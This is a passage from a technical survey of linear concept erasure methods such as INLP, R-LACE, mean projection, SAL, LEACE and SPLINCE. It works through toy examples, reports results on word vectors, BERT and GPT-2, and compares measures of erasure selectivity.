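The least accurate classifier gives the best erasure. A researcher who stops once accuracy falls below 55 per cent would need two rounds with λ = 0 or 1 but only one with λ = 9. The loss function can also affect the direction. Without a penalty, all the usual loss functions give the same direction for these two clouds, but on less regular data an SVM and a logistic classifier can give different ones.

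Whether a small remainder triggers another round depends on the amount of data. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, ran simulations in which the first round left part of the target behind. All 20 runs went on to a second round with 4,000 examples, but only 15 did with 1,000.

In their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, at between 35 and 300, and they call one of these choices somewhat arbitrary. Later reruns of their word-vector experiment differ in how many rounds it takes before a classifier separates male-biased from female-biased words no better than chance. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed 14, whereas 20 were not enough in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Different classifier settings are a likely reason.

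For classification tasks, Ravfogel and colleagues train each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task, such as a single profession. This makes the edit more likely to hide gender within every profession as well as across the whole dataset. If a classifier fails to predict gender in one round, it may be too early to stop, because a classifier trained on another profession may still succeed.

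### Word vectors

The first test of INLP used GloVe, a set of pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words and measured each one's position along the direction from "she" to "he". They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards each end as female-biased or male-biased, added 7,500 neutral words, and ran 35 rounds of INLP with a linear SVM.

A linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly before the edit, but its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent afterwards. An MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent, while an SVM with a curved boundary was at chance. The failure of one nonlinear classifier therefore does not show that the information has been removed.

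Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether INLP did better than earlier methods only because it removed more directions. They compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten hand-picked differences between word vectors, such as "woman" minus "man". The accuracy of a linear classifier fell to 54.4 per cent with INLP, but only to 80.7 per cent with the hand-picked directions. The hand-picked set included the difference between "she" and "he", which had been used to define the labels. Deleting that direction did not hide the labels because other coordinates are correlated with it. They inferred that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions, which later work disputes.

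Some traces of stereotypes remained after the edit. Professions that were originally male-biased or female-biased still tended to have neighbours with the same original bias, and the correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. When Ravfogel and colleagues released the edited vectors, they urged users not to treat them as gender-neutral.

The effect on other information is harder to judge. On SimLex-999, which tests how well distances between word vectors match people's judgements of similarity, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after the projection. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising, since a projection can only remove information. They suggested that many words have a large gender component that plays no part in people's judgements.

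Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing INLP's later rounds with random projections. Most of the improvement had come between rounds 8 and 14, when linear classifiers were already close to chance. Eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random projections gave an average correlation of 0.486, nearly the same as the full 35 rounds. Even 35 random projections without INLP gave 0.447. Most of the gain therefore came from having fewer dimensions and is not evidence that the erasure was selective. The results also suggest that many of the 35 rounds had little more effect than deleting random directions.

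Changes in words' nearest neighbours show the damage more directly. Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after the edit, and judged the changes harmless. Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted 43 changes among the 120 neighbours. Many are minor. For example, "ordered" replaced "purchase" as a neighbour of "order".

The neighbours of first names changed much more, with 56 of 66 replaced. Those of "sophia" went from "anna", "lydia" and "julia" to "hagia", "antipolis" and "topkapi". The edit seems to have removed part of what marks a word as a first name, as well as gender, because removing gender alone would probably have left first names of either gender as the nearest neighbours.

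### Tweets and biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues then used INLP to make classifiers fairer. They measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap, the difference between two groups in how often the classifier correctly identifies members of a class. If it identifies 80 per cent of male surgeons as surgeons but 60 per cent of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.20.

In a controlled test, a classifier predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad, and INLP was used to erase whether it was written in African American or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common in each class, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80 per cent of the sad ones were in Standard American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent.

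Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in the unbalanced case, because dialect helps to predict the label and the classifier can no longer use it. But 67 per cent is below the 75 per cent that INLP left in the balanced case, which suggests that INLP removed information about sentiment too. Most of the loss came after about the first 180 rounds. Until then the gap shrank considerably while accuracy barely changed, and afterwards both dropped faster.

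The larger test used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A logistic classifier predicted the profession from one of three representations: word counts, the sum of the text's FastText word vectors, or BERT's final-layer summary of the text. The table gives results before and after INLP. The gap is the root mean square over the professions, and the last row gives the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women.

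| | Word counts | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of INLP | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Profession accuracy (%) | 78.2 → 80.1 | 78.1 → 73.0 | 80.9 → 75.2 |
| True-positive-rate gap | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| Correlation with share of women | 0.894 → 0.670 | 0.896 → 0.425 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

INLP cut the gap by 39 to 52 per cent, but lowered accuracy by five to six points with FastText and BERT. Accuracy rose with word counts, though this gain may not be reliable, since Haghighatkhah and colleagues report 77.1 per cent accuracy after INLP on the same task.

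The erased directions may explain some of the lost accuracy. With FastText, the words closest to the first direction were pronouns such as "his" and "herself". Those closest to later directions included years such as "1935" and words such as "Papers" and "Categories". Ravfogel and colleagues could not tell whether these reflected subtle differences between men's and women's biographies or noise in the data. If they were noise, erasing those later directions removed other information for no benefit.

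*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* repeated the BERT experiment after compressing the representations to 300 dimensions, and measured how well a new linear classifier could predict gender. One round of INLP lowered accuracy on gender only from 99.3 to 99.0 per cent. After 100 rounds it was 53.2 per cent, about the same as always guessing the more common gender, but accuracy on professions had dropped from 79.1 to 71.9 per cent.

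Accuracy on professions fell much less when BERT had first been fine-tuned to predict them, from 85.1 to 85.0 per cent after 100 rounds. A linear classifier could then barely predict gender, with its accuracy down from 96.9 to 53.0 per cent. But most of the unequal treatment remained, as the true-positive-rate gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.113.

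## Erasing a concept with a single projection

INLP often needs many rounds because it deletes the direction that best predicts a concept, which is usually not the direction whose deletion hides it. Later methods search directly for the direction whose deletion hides the concept. For a concept with two values, they need to delete only one dimension, and most compute it from averages over the data without training a classifier.

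### R-LACE: a projection against a classifier

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues set up erasure as a minimax game. One player chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor and tries to make its loss small. The other chooses an orthogonal projection P that deletes k dimensions and tries to make the loss large:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ),

where xₙ is a representation, yₙ its concept label and ℓ the loss. This resembles adversarial training, except that the network stays frozen and the second player can only project. The user picks k, ideally the smallest value that makes the predictor useless.

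With squared error as the loss, the game can be solved exactly by projecting out the direction of the cross-covariance Xᵀy. No coordinate then covaries with the label, so the best weights are zero and the predictor gives the average label for every input. This removes only one dimension. INLP generally starts with a different direction and may need to remove more, so it is not optimal for linear regression.

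INLP is optimal for losses in the form of a Rayleigh quotient, θᵀAθ / θᵀθ, where A is a symmetric matrix. An example is partial least squares, which finds the direction whose scores have the largest covariance with the label. The best direction is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, and the next best at right angles to it is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue. Deleting the top k eigenvectors leaves the predictor with the next eigenvector, and deleting any other k dimensions would leave it with a direction at least as good. INLP finds and deletes these top eigenvectors, one per round.

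In the INLP example, where the two clouds are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the direction with the largest covariance with the class is horizontal, so INLP with this loss would finish in one round. Least squares also accounts for the noise that the two coordinates share, and this tilted the first direction to (1, −0.5).

For logistic regression, Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution. The difficulty is that an average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, halfway between deleting the horizontal coordinate and deleting the vertical one is a map that halves both. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE) allows such partial deletions during training, which makes the problem easier to optimise. It repeats three steps:

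1. Keep P fixed and adjust the classifier slightly to lower its loss.
2. Keep the classifier fixed and adjust P slightly to raise the loss.
3. Replace P with the nearest matrix in the permitted set.

On the GloVe word vectors, deleting one direction found by R-LACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100 per cent to almost 50. This undercuts the earlier inference that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. Nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90 per cent accuracy.

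Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small photographs of faces, where the edit is visible. When the concept was "smile", the projection blurred the area around the mouth. When it was "glasses", the projection added something like sunglasses to every face. Erasure makes the classes look alike, which it can do by adding the concept to every image. The glasses result therefore counts as a successful erasure, because the pixels no longer show who was wearing glasses.

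### Mean projection

Mean projection, a method by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, projects out the difference between the average representations of two classes, without an adversarial game. With n classes, it projects out n − 1 such differences.

In the two-cloud example, the centres differ only along the horizontal axis, so mean projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂) and both centres to the origin. INLP did not find this single deletion. The horizontal coordinate has a variance of 1 within each cloud, and the distance of the centres from the midpoint adds another 1, so the mean squared change is 2.

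Every point contributes to a mean, whereas an SVM's direction can depend on a few points at the edges of the classes. But a few outliers can pull a mean away from where most of the points lie, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a second version that uses Tukey medians. The depth of a location is the smallest number of data points on either side of any line through it, counting points on the line. The Tukey median is the deepest location. In higher dimensions, planes and their equivalents replace lines.

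The paper proves that once the difference between the Tukey medians is projected out, any linear classifier misclassifies at least n/(d + 1) points, where n is the number of points in the smaller class and d is the number of dimensions. With 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, that guarantees only 25 errors among 15,000 words. No single projection can do much better in the worst case, but typical data is far from the worst case. Tukey medians are also very slow to compute in hundreds of dimensions, so the paper recommends using the mean in practice.

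### Spectral attribute removal

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL starts from the cross-covariance matrix, which has one row per coordinate of the representation and one column per label. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives pairs of directions, one in the representation space and one in the label space, ranked by how strongly they vary together. SAL removes the first k representation directions.

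SAL is close to two older techniques. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the representations vary most, regardless of the labels. Canonical correlation analysis uses the labels but ranks directions by correlation, which ignores how large the variation is. SAL uses covariance instead, so that the representation keeps its original scale.

The user chooses k by setting a threshold for how much smaller the next singular value must be than the first. Stopping early keeps more dimensions but leaves some covariance with the concept, while setting k to the rank of the matrix removes all of it. For a two-valued concept, the rank is 1 and SAL is the same as mean projection.

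One of Shao and colleagues' results seems to conflict with this. On GloVe vectors with a binary gender label, deleting the first SAL direction did not lower a linear classifier's accuracy, while deleting the first two lowered it to 50.2 per cent. They may have used one column per class without first subtracting the averages. In that case, the first direction would mostly reflect the average word vector, which the two classes share, and only the second would separate the classes.

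### Why equal means are enough

All these methods remove some relationship between averages. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean. Their definition of guardedness covers all convex losses. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average loss of the individual predictions. Squared error and logistic loss are convex, but the number of mistakes is not.

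First suppose that the means are equal, and take any linear predictor, with score b + w·x.

1. All the members of a class have the same label. By convexity, their average loss is at least the loss of their average score.
2. The predictor is linear, so the average score of a class is the score of its mean.
3. The classes share one mean, so this score is the same for all of them.
4. The predictor's overall loss is therefore at least that of a predictor that gives this one score to every input and ignores the representation.

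For the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor has a lower logistic loss than the best constant one. Let y be 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of inputs with the concept. The best constant predictor always outputs the probability p. Starting from this predictor, where the weights on the representation x are zero, the gradient of the average loss with respect to those weights is the average of (p − y)x, which equals minus the covariance between x and y. If any coordinate of x had a non-zero covariance with y, a small weight of the same sign on that coordinate would lower the loss, which contradicts the assumption. So the cross-covariance must be zero.

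The last step connects the cross-covariance to the means. For each class i, with label zᵢ equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else,

Cov(x, zᵢ) = (share of inputs in class i) × (mean of class i − overall mean).

Every class has some members, so this is zero for all classes exactly when all the means agree.

For any edit of the form Px + b, the new cross-covariance is P times the old one, so by the theorem the edit guards the concept if and only if P maps every column of the old cross-covariance to zero. Mean projection meets this condition, as does SAL with k equal to the rank. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* groups both with LEACE as methods that mainly target first moments (averages).

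The theorem also implies that, for a two-valued concept with k = 1 and logistic loss, R-LACE converges to mean projection if training succeeds. R-LACE's projection is optimal when the classifier can do no better than a constant predictor, which requires the two classes to have equal means after projection. Mean projection is the only orthogonal projection that removes one dimension and makes the means equal. Subtracting one class mean from the other therefore gives the exact direction that R-LACE approximates through training.

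### LEACE

Guardedness determines which directions P must map to zero, but it does not determine where the points land. In the example, P must flatten the horizontal direction, but it can flatten it onto any line through the origin that is not horizontal. Mean projection uses the vertical axis. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) chooses the line that makes the mean squared change as small as possible. Its formula is

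r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean. The computation has three stages:

1. Whiten. Subtract μ and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix.
2. Project. Multiply by Q, the orthogonal projection onto the directions that vary with the concept in whitened coordinates. This isolates the part of the point that LEACE will remove.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by W⁺, which undoes W, and subtract the result from x.

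For a two-valued concept and data with a mean of zero, this reduces to the oblique projection x − (w·x / w·m)m, where m is the vector from one class mean to the other and w is the weight vector of the best least-squares probe. In the example, m points along (1, 0) and w along (1, −0.5). The projection therefore subtracts x₁ − 0.5x₂ from a point's first coordinate, which moves the point horizontally to (0.5x₂, x₂).

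We can see why this is the smallest possible change by considering each coordinate separately. The vertical coordinate has no covariance with the class, so it can stay as it is. The horizontal coordinate must be replaced by a multiple of the vertical one, since these multiples are the only linear functions of the point that have no covariance with the class. The best replacement is the multiple closest to the original value on average, which we can find by ordinary regression. The slope is the covariance of the two coordinates divided by the variance of the vertical one, 0.5/1 = 0.5. Mean projection sets the horizontal coordinate to zero instead, which discards the part of it that can be predicted from the vertical coordinate.

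| Edit | (x₁, x₂) goes to | Class centres afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂) | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) | 1.4 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | both (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | both (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | both (0, 0) | 1.75 |

One round of INLP projects the points onto the line through the origin and (1, 2), and LEACE projects them onto the same line. INLP moves each point at right angles to that line, which leaves the two centres apart. LEACE moves each point parallel to the segment joining the centres, so both centres land on the same point.

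An oblique projection can usually erase a concept with less change to the data than an orthogonal one. Earlier researchers had assumed that erasure should use orthogonal projections, because these send each point to the nearest place on a given line. Belrose and colleagues point out that the line is not given in advance, so it can be chosen to reduce the change. In their four-point example, the best orthogonal erasure has a mean squared change of 2, and the best oblique erasure has a mean squared change of 1.

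Each coordinate is a separate regression problem, so the solution does not depend on how heavily each coordinate is weighted when measuring the change. Rescaling a coordinate also does not affect what LEACE removes, though it does affect what mean projection and SAL remove. The same formula applies to more than two classes, and LEACE removes at most one dimension fewer than the number of classes, so at most 17 for 18 part-of-speech tags. It also works for a numerical concept such as age, but the guarantee then covers only predictors fitted by least squares.

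An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection through the origin never does. In the example, LEACE sends (0, 2) to (1, 2), which is about 12 per cent longer. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE to every layer of a language model in turn, the representations in some models grew until the computation broke down. They fixed this by taking a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and an orthogonal projection that erases the same concept. Any such average still maps the cross-covariance to zero, so the guarantee still holds.

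A smaller edit is possible if each input's label is known at the time of the edit. *Oracle LEACE* shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. In the example, this moves one cloud left by 1 and the other right by 1, for a mean squared change of 1, and the data still vary along both dimensions. A linear map has to lower the rank because it applies the same transformation to every input, whereas Oracle LEACE shifts each class differently. It cannot be used to hide an attribute that the user does not already know.

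### Protecting a task with SPLINCE

LEACE minimises the size of the edit, which is meant to preserve other information, but it doesn't use data on which information matters. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) choose the line to suit a particular task. They called the method SPLICE in the first version, from June 2025, and renamed it SPLINCE in the published version, for "Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation".

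SPLINCE imposes two conditions on P. It must map the representation's cross-covariance with the concept to zero, as in LEACE, and it must leave the cross-covariance with the task label exactly as it was. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE takes the one with the smallest mean squared change. The formula is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

The columns of U span the whitened directions that have no covariance with the concept, and the columns of V span the directions that the result must fill, including those of the task. A solution exists only if the concept and the task share no direction.

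Suppose the task label in the two-cloud example has the same covariance with both coordinates, so the task's direction is (1, 1). LEACE would map this direction to (0.5, 1), and mean projection would map it to (0, 1). SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which leaves (1, 1) unchanged and still erases the concept. Its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.75 for LEACE.

LEACE can change a task direction even when it is at right angles to the concept direction. Here it turns (0, 1) into (0.5, 1), so a task that varied only with the vertical coordinate now also varies with the horizontal one. LEACE and SPLINCE agree only if the concept and task directions are at right angles after whitening, as (1, 0) and (1, 2) are in this example.

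The change SPLINCE makes to the data grows steeply as the task's direction gets closer to the concept's. If the task's direction were (1, 0.1), SPLINCE would have to map (x₁, x₂) to (10x₂, x₂), and the mean squared change would be 92. To keep the covariance intact, it would have to scale up a small part of the data to replace the large part it removed.

None of these choices matters if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited data without a penalty on its weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that delete the same directions then lead to identical predictions. In the example, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all keep only x₂, and a classifier can multiply it by any number. The three methods can therefore be equivalent in the hiring scenario, where a company retrains the last layer.

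Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE give different results when the next layer stays frozen. If that layer adds the two coordinates, its output is x₂ after mean projection, 1.5x₂ after LEACE and 2x₂ after SPLINCE. The results also differ if retraining penalises large weights. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces a score of 2x₂ is 4 after mean projection, 3.2 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE, so the same prediction incurs a different penalty under each method. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE does better than LEACE and SAL in tests of both settings.

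### Limits of the guarantee

As the four-cluster example showed, a linear classifier can beat chance on a guarded concept, and outliers can increase its margin over chance. Suppose that the representation is a single number and two classes are equally common. The first class is always at 0, and the second is at −3 a quarter of the time and at 1 otherwise, so both have mean 0. The concept is therefore guarded, and LEACE would leave the data unchanged. A classifier that puts everything above 0.5 in the second class is still right about all of the first class and three quarters of the second, or 87.5 per cent overall.

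The theorem still holds, because convex losses penalise a confident mistake heavily. A linear score that is high at 1 is very low at −3, and the loss on those few points cancels the gain on the rest. An error count treats all mistakes equally, however far away they are. The same sensitivity to outliers led Haghighatkhah and colleagues to consider medians. The median of the second class is 1, so a method based on medians would have treated the two classes as different.

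A predictor can score low on a test of information and still be highly accurate. In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues describe a predictor that always gives the correct label a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 51 per cent, the predictor is always right, but its loss is 0.97 bits per label, close to the 1 bit it would lose by giving both labels equal probability. Larger weights would lower the loss of such a linear predictor, so the problem arises mainly when a penalty keeps the probe's weights small.

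The guarantee also covers only direct prediction of the concept, so a classifier for another task might still reveal it indirectly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the concept and the task both have two values, if predictors report only one of two fixed probabilities. This is because a linear classifier that guesses gender from a linear sentiment classifier's yes-or-no answer is equivalent to a single linear classifier applied to the representation, which guardedness already covers.

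They prove a similar result for accuracy. If men and women are equally common and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 52 per cent accuracy, then a linear yes-or-no classifier for any other task has rates of "yes" predictions for men and women that differ by at most four percentage points. This holds even if men and women are unequally represented within each class of the task.

The protection fails with more classes. In the example with four clusters, one in each quadrant of the sheet, the concept is present in the upper right and lower left. A four-class linear classifier can have one weight vector pointing into each quadrant and predict the class with the highest score. Each score is a linear function of the point, but choosing the highest is not a linear operation. The predicted class identifies the quadrant, which determines whether the concept is present. Some earlier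 arguments for linear erasure assumed that a language model's last layer could not recover an erased concept because the layer is linear. That assumption does not hold, because the layer also picks among many options.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a classifier's predictions could reveal gender after R-LACE had erased it from BERT's representations of biographies. They trained classifiers to make the predicted class reveal as much about gender as possible, and four to eight classes were enough to recover it completely. This shows that a leak is possible, but these classifiers were trained to produce one. In tests with pairs of professions, classifiers trained to predict the profession leaked little.

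*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) adds two checks to the usual linear probe. One trains separate probes within each class of the task, and the other uses an MLP. The paper reports that its method preserves the task better at the same level of linear leakage, but does not claim that it removes the concept completely.

Equal means on the data used to fit an edit do not guarantee equal means on new data. Ravfogel and colleagues do not establish how large the difference can be.

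Nonlinear erasure methods also protect against only some kinds of classifier. Shao and colleagues apply SAL to nonlinear functions of the coordinates, such as their products. In the four-cluster case, the product of the two coordinates gives the concept, so this version could find it. But Belrose and colleagues note that edits fitted to one family of functions have not generalised well to others. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

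### One direction in GPT-2

An informal experiment described on an online forum illustrates how much the choice of direction can matter inside a working network. The experimenter trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations between layers 23 and 24 of the 48 in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, then projected out the classifier's direction while the model ran. This is one round of INLP. A new classifier was still right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent before the projection, and the model's text hardly changed.

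Projecting out one R-LACE direction instead lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 50 per cent and changed the text much more. The model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The same pattern appeared for left-wing and right-wing politics.

The geometry of mean projection explains much of this. The cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and R-LACE's was 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 degrees. If R-LACE had come close to the exact solution, its direction was roughly that of the difference between the class means. Deleting the classifier's direction would then have left 80 per cent of the distance between the means, which the later layers could still use.

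The classifier's direction separated the classes cleanly but by a small amount, while the R-LACE direction had a large difference in activation. The author's first explanation had these the wrong way round because the titles of two plots had been swapped. The correction removed most of the puzzle, since it is less surprising that a network responds to large differences. The author later added that the work of Haghighatkhah and colleagues explained the rest.

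Ravfogel replied that the discrepancy had surprised INLP's inventors too. R-LACE had started as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. Ravfogel also rejected the idea that INLP needs so many directions because it generalises poorly to new data, since it needs them on its training data too. Ravfogel agreed with critics that both methods find correlations and do not establish what causes a model's behaviour.

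The evidence is thin, with three sample texts per prompt. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, also reports that repeated runs of R-LACE gave different results. A large effect on the text doesn't show that an edit removed only gender. The GPT-2 experiment's author repeated it on a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, and found that deleting the R-LACE direction damaged the model's output on every subject.

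## Measuring and comparing the selectivity of erasure methods

Erasure is clearly not selective when deleting one direction damages a model's output on every subject, as it did in GPT-Neo-125M. But a handful of generated texts isn't enough to measure how poor the selectivity is, or to tell whether another method would have done better. Researchers mostly use three measures, which can give different rankings of the methods: how far an edit moves the representations, how much accuracy drops on other tasks, and how much the output of a probe for another concept changes.

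### Distance moved and accuracy on other tasks

The mean squared change, which LEACE minimises, needs no second concept or extra labels, but it depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models. So Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, divide the total squared change by the total squared distance of the points from their mean. An edit that sends every point to the mean scores 1. In the two-cloud example, the score is 0.58 for LEACE, 0.67 for mean projection and 1 for two rounds of INLP.

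Distance weights all directions equally, though. If a concept depends on a direction in which the data hardly vary, an edit can destroy the concept while barely moving the points. An edit can also move the points far along a direction that no later layer uses, which does no harm.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, find the half of the dataset nearest to each point before and after the edit, and compute how much the two halves overlap. Unchanged neighbourhoods score 1 and random ones 0.5. This measure of geometry can be a poor guide to an edit's effect on meaning. On GloVe vectors, two versions of their eraser scored 0.75 and 0.76, but the vectors' correlation with people's judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.45 with the first version and to 0.64 with the second.

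Accuracy on another task measures the damage more directly, but only for the tasks tested. Researchers also usually retrain the task's classifier on the edited representations, which lets it compensate for some of the changes. Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained without a weight penalty makes the same predictions after LEACE as after mean projection, so its accuracy cannot be used to compare those two methods. If the erased concept helps to predict the task's labels, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable and is not evidence against the method.

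Erasure methods are also hard to compare when one erases more of the target concept but does more damage. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) therefore lets each method lower accuracy on a control concept by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points, and compares how well a new probe can still predict the target. If a method exceeds the limit in some setting, that setting is left out of its average. The average then covers only the easier cases, so it is hard to interpret without the number of settings included.

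### Completeness, erasure selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues score the removal and the damage on one scale, using what they call validation probes, which are not used to construct the edit. They train one probe for the target concept and one for each other concept of interest on separate, unedited data, then freeze the probes. Each probe gives a probability to every value of its concept.

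The scores compare these probabilities using the total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a concept with two values, δ is the absolute change in the probability of either value.

- **Completeness of a removal:** c = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(P̂, U). Here P̂ is the target probe's output after the edit, k is the number of values the concept can take, and U gives each of them the same probability. A probe that is undecided scores 1, and a probe that is certain scores 0.
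- **Completeness of a switch:** c = 1 − δ(P̂, P\*), where P\* gives all the probability to the value that the edit was meant to produce, such as "plural" for a singular subject.
- **Erasure selectivity:** s = 1 − δ(P̂ⱼ, Pⱼ)/m, where Pⱼ and P̂ⱼ are the outputs of the probe for another concept j before and after the edit. The divisor m is the furthest that output could have moved, which is 1 minus the smallest probability in Pⱼ.
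- **Reliability:** R = 2CS/(C + S), the harmonic mean of average completeness C and average erasure selectivity S.

Suppose an edit targets the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, and the predicted probabilities of a frozen probe for the number of another noun change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3). The distance between them is 0.2 and the largest possible distance was 0.9, so erasure selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. The probe's accuracy would not change, because its most probable answer is still the same.

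The same shift lowers the score more if the probe was initially undecided. Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) gives a score of 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A shift towards the correct answer also lowers the score, so this kind of erasure selectivity measures disturbance and not only loss.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. If the target probe was certain, an edit that does nothing has a reliability of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

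### Subject and verb in BERT

Canby and colleagues applied these scores to BERT's choice of verb form. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The target concept was the number of the subject, and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the gap. The sentences came from Wikipedia, and about 305,000 of them formed the test set. About 50,000 of the test sentences had a noun in the position of "keys".

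Besides INLP and R-LACE, they tested methods that switch the concept to its opposite value. AlterRep uses the classifiers from INLP, but moves a representation's component along a classifier's direction to the other side of the boundary, at a strength the user chooses, instead of setting it to zero. Three other methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) train an MLP probe and use its gradient to find a change that makes the probe predict the opposite number, while limiting how much each coordinate can change.

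The table gives results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Erasure selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 8 dimensions | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE, 33 dimensions | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
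| AutoAttack | Nonlinear switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

AlterRep scores higher than INLP and R-LACE entirely because of its completeness. The two removal methods have slightly better erasure selectivity. The gradient methods disturb the other noun's number far more in this layer, although they were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9. AlterRep was the most reliable only in the last three layers. INLP and R-LACE had the lowest reliability in nearly every layer.

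The erasure selectivity figures depend on a probe that did little better than always guessing "singular". It predicted the other noun's number with 88.4 per cent accuracy, and about 82 per cent of those nouns are singular. The target probe's accuracy was 99.4 per cent. None of the six methods removes a random subspace of the same size, so the comparison does not show how much of the disturbance comes from deleting any 8 or 33 dimensions.

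Some of the disturbance may come from a correlation in the data between the number of the subject and the number of the noun after it. The second noun is plural in about 14 per cent of the sentences with a singular subject and 29 per cent of those with a plural one. Canby and colleagues removed this correlation from the data for the validation probes but kept it in the data for fitting the edits, because researchers often cannot remove it in practice.

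### What a low completeness score means

Canby and colleagues conclude from these results that removal is far less reliable than switching and may not be an effective way to test what a model uses. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the frozen probe still gave on average about 83 per cent of the probability to one of the two numbers. The score does not depend on whether that number was correct.

Their own explanation suggests that the probe was guessing. A representation switched to plural has natural counterparts, such as those of a sentence with "boy" changed to "boys", but no English sentence has a subject whose number has been "nullified". The probe learned only from natural representations, so its output on an unnatural one may mean little. They think this problem, more than any fault of INLP or R-LACE, produced the low scores, and they note in support that AlterRep used the same classifiers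 as INLP.

The two clouds show how this can happen. Their best linear probe subtracts half the vertical coordinate from the horizontal one to cancel shared noise. If we freeze this probe and apply mean projection, which sets the horizontal coordinate to zero, the probe's output depends on the vertical coordinate alone. It gives a point at (0, 1) a 79 per cent probability of belonging to the left-hand class, and a point at (0, −1) the same probability of belonging to the right-hand one. These predictions carry no information about the class, since the vertical coordinate has the same distribution in both classes.

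| Edit | Completeness, frozen probe | Accuracy of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 1.00 | 65% |
| Mean projection | 0.57 | 50% |
| LEACE | 1.00 | 50% |

One round of INLP gets a perfect score because it deletes exactly the direction that this frozen probe uses, yet a refitted probe can still partly predict the class. Mean projection scores only 0.57, although a refitted probe can no longer predict the class. Completeness measured with a frozen probe can therefore underestimate or overestimate the information that remains.

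The formulas also make removal harder than switching. A removal has to bring each point to where the probe is undecided, and overshooting is as bad as falling short. A switch only has to get the point past the boundary. Going further doesn't reduce completeness, but it can reduce erasure selectivity, which is where AlterRep and the gradient methods do worse.

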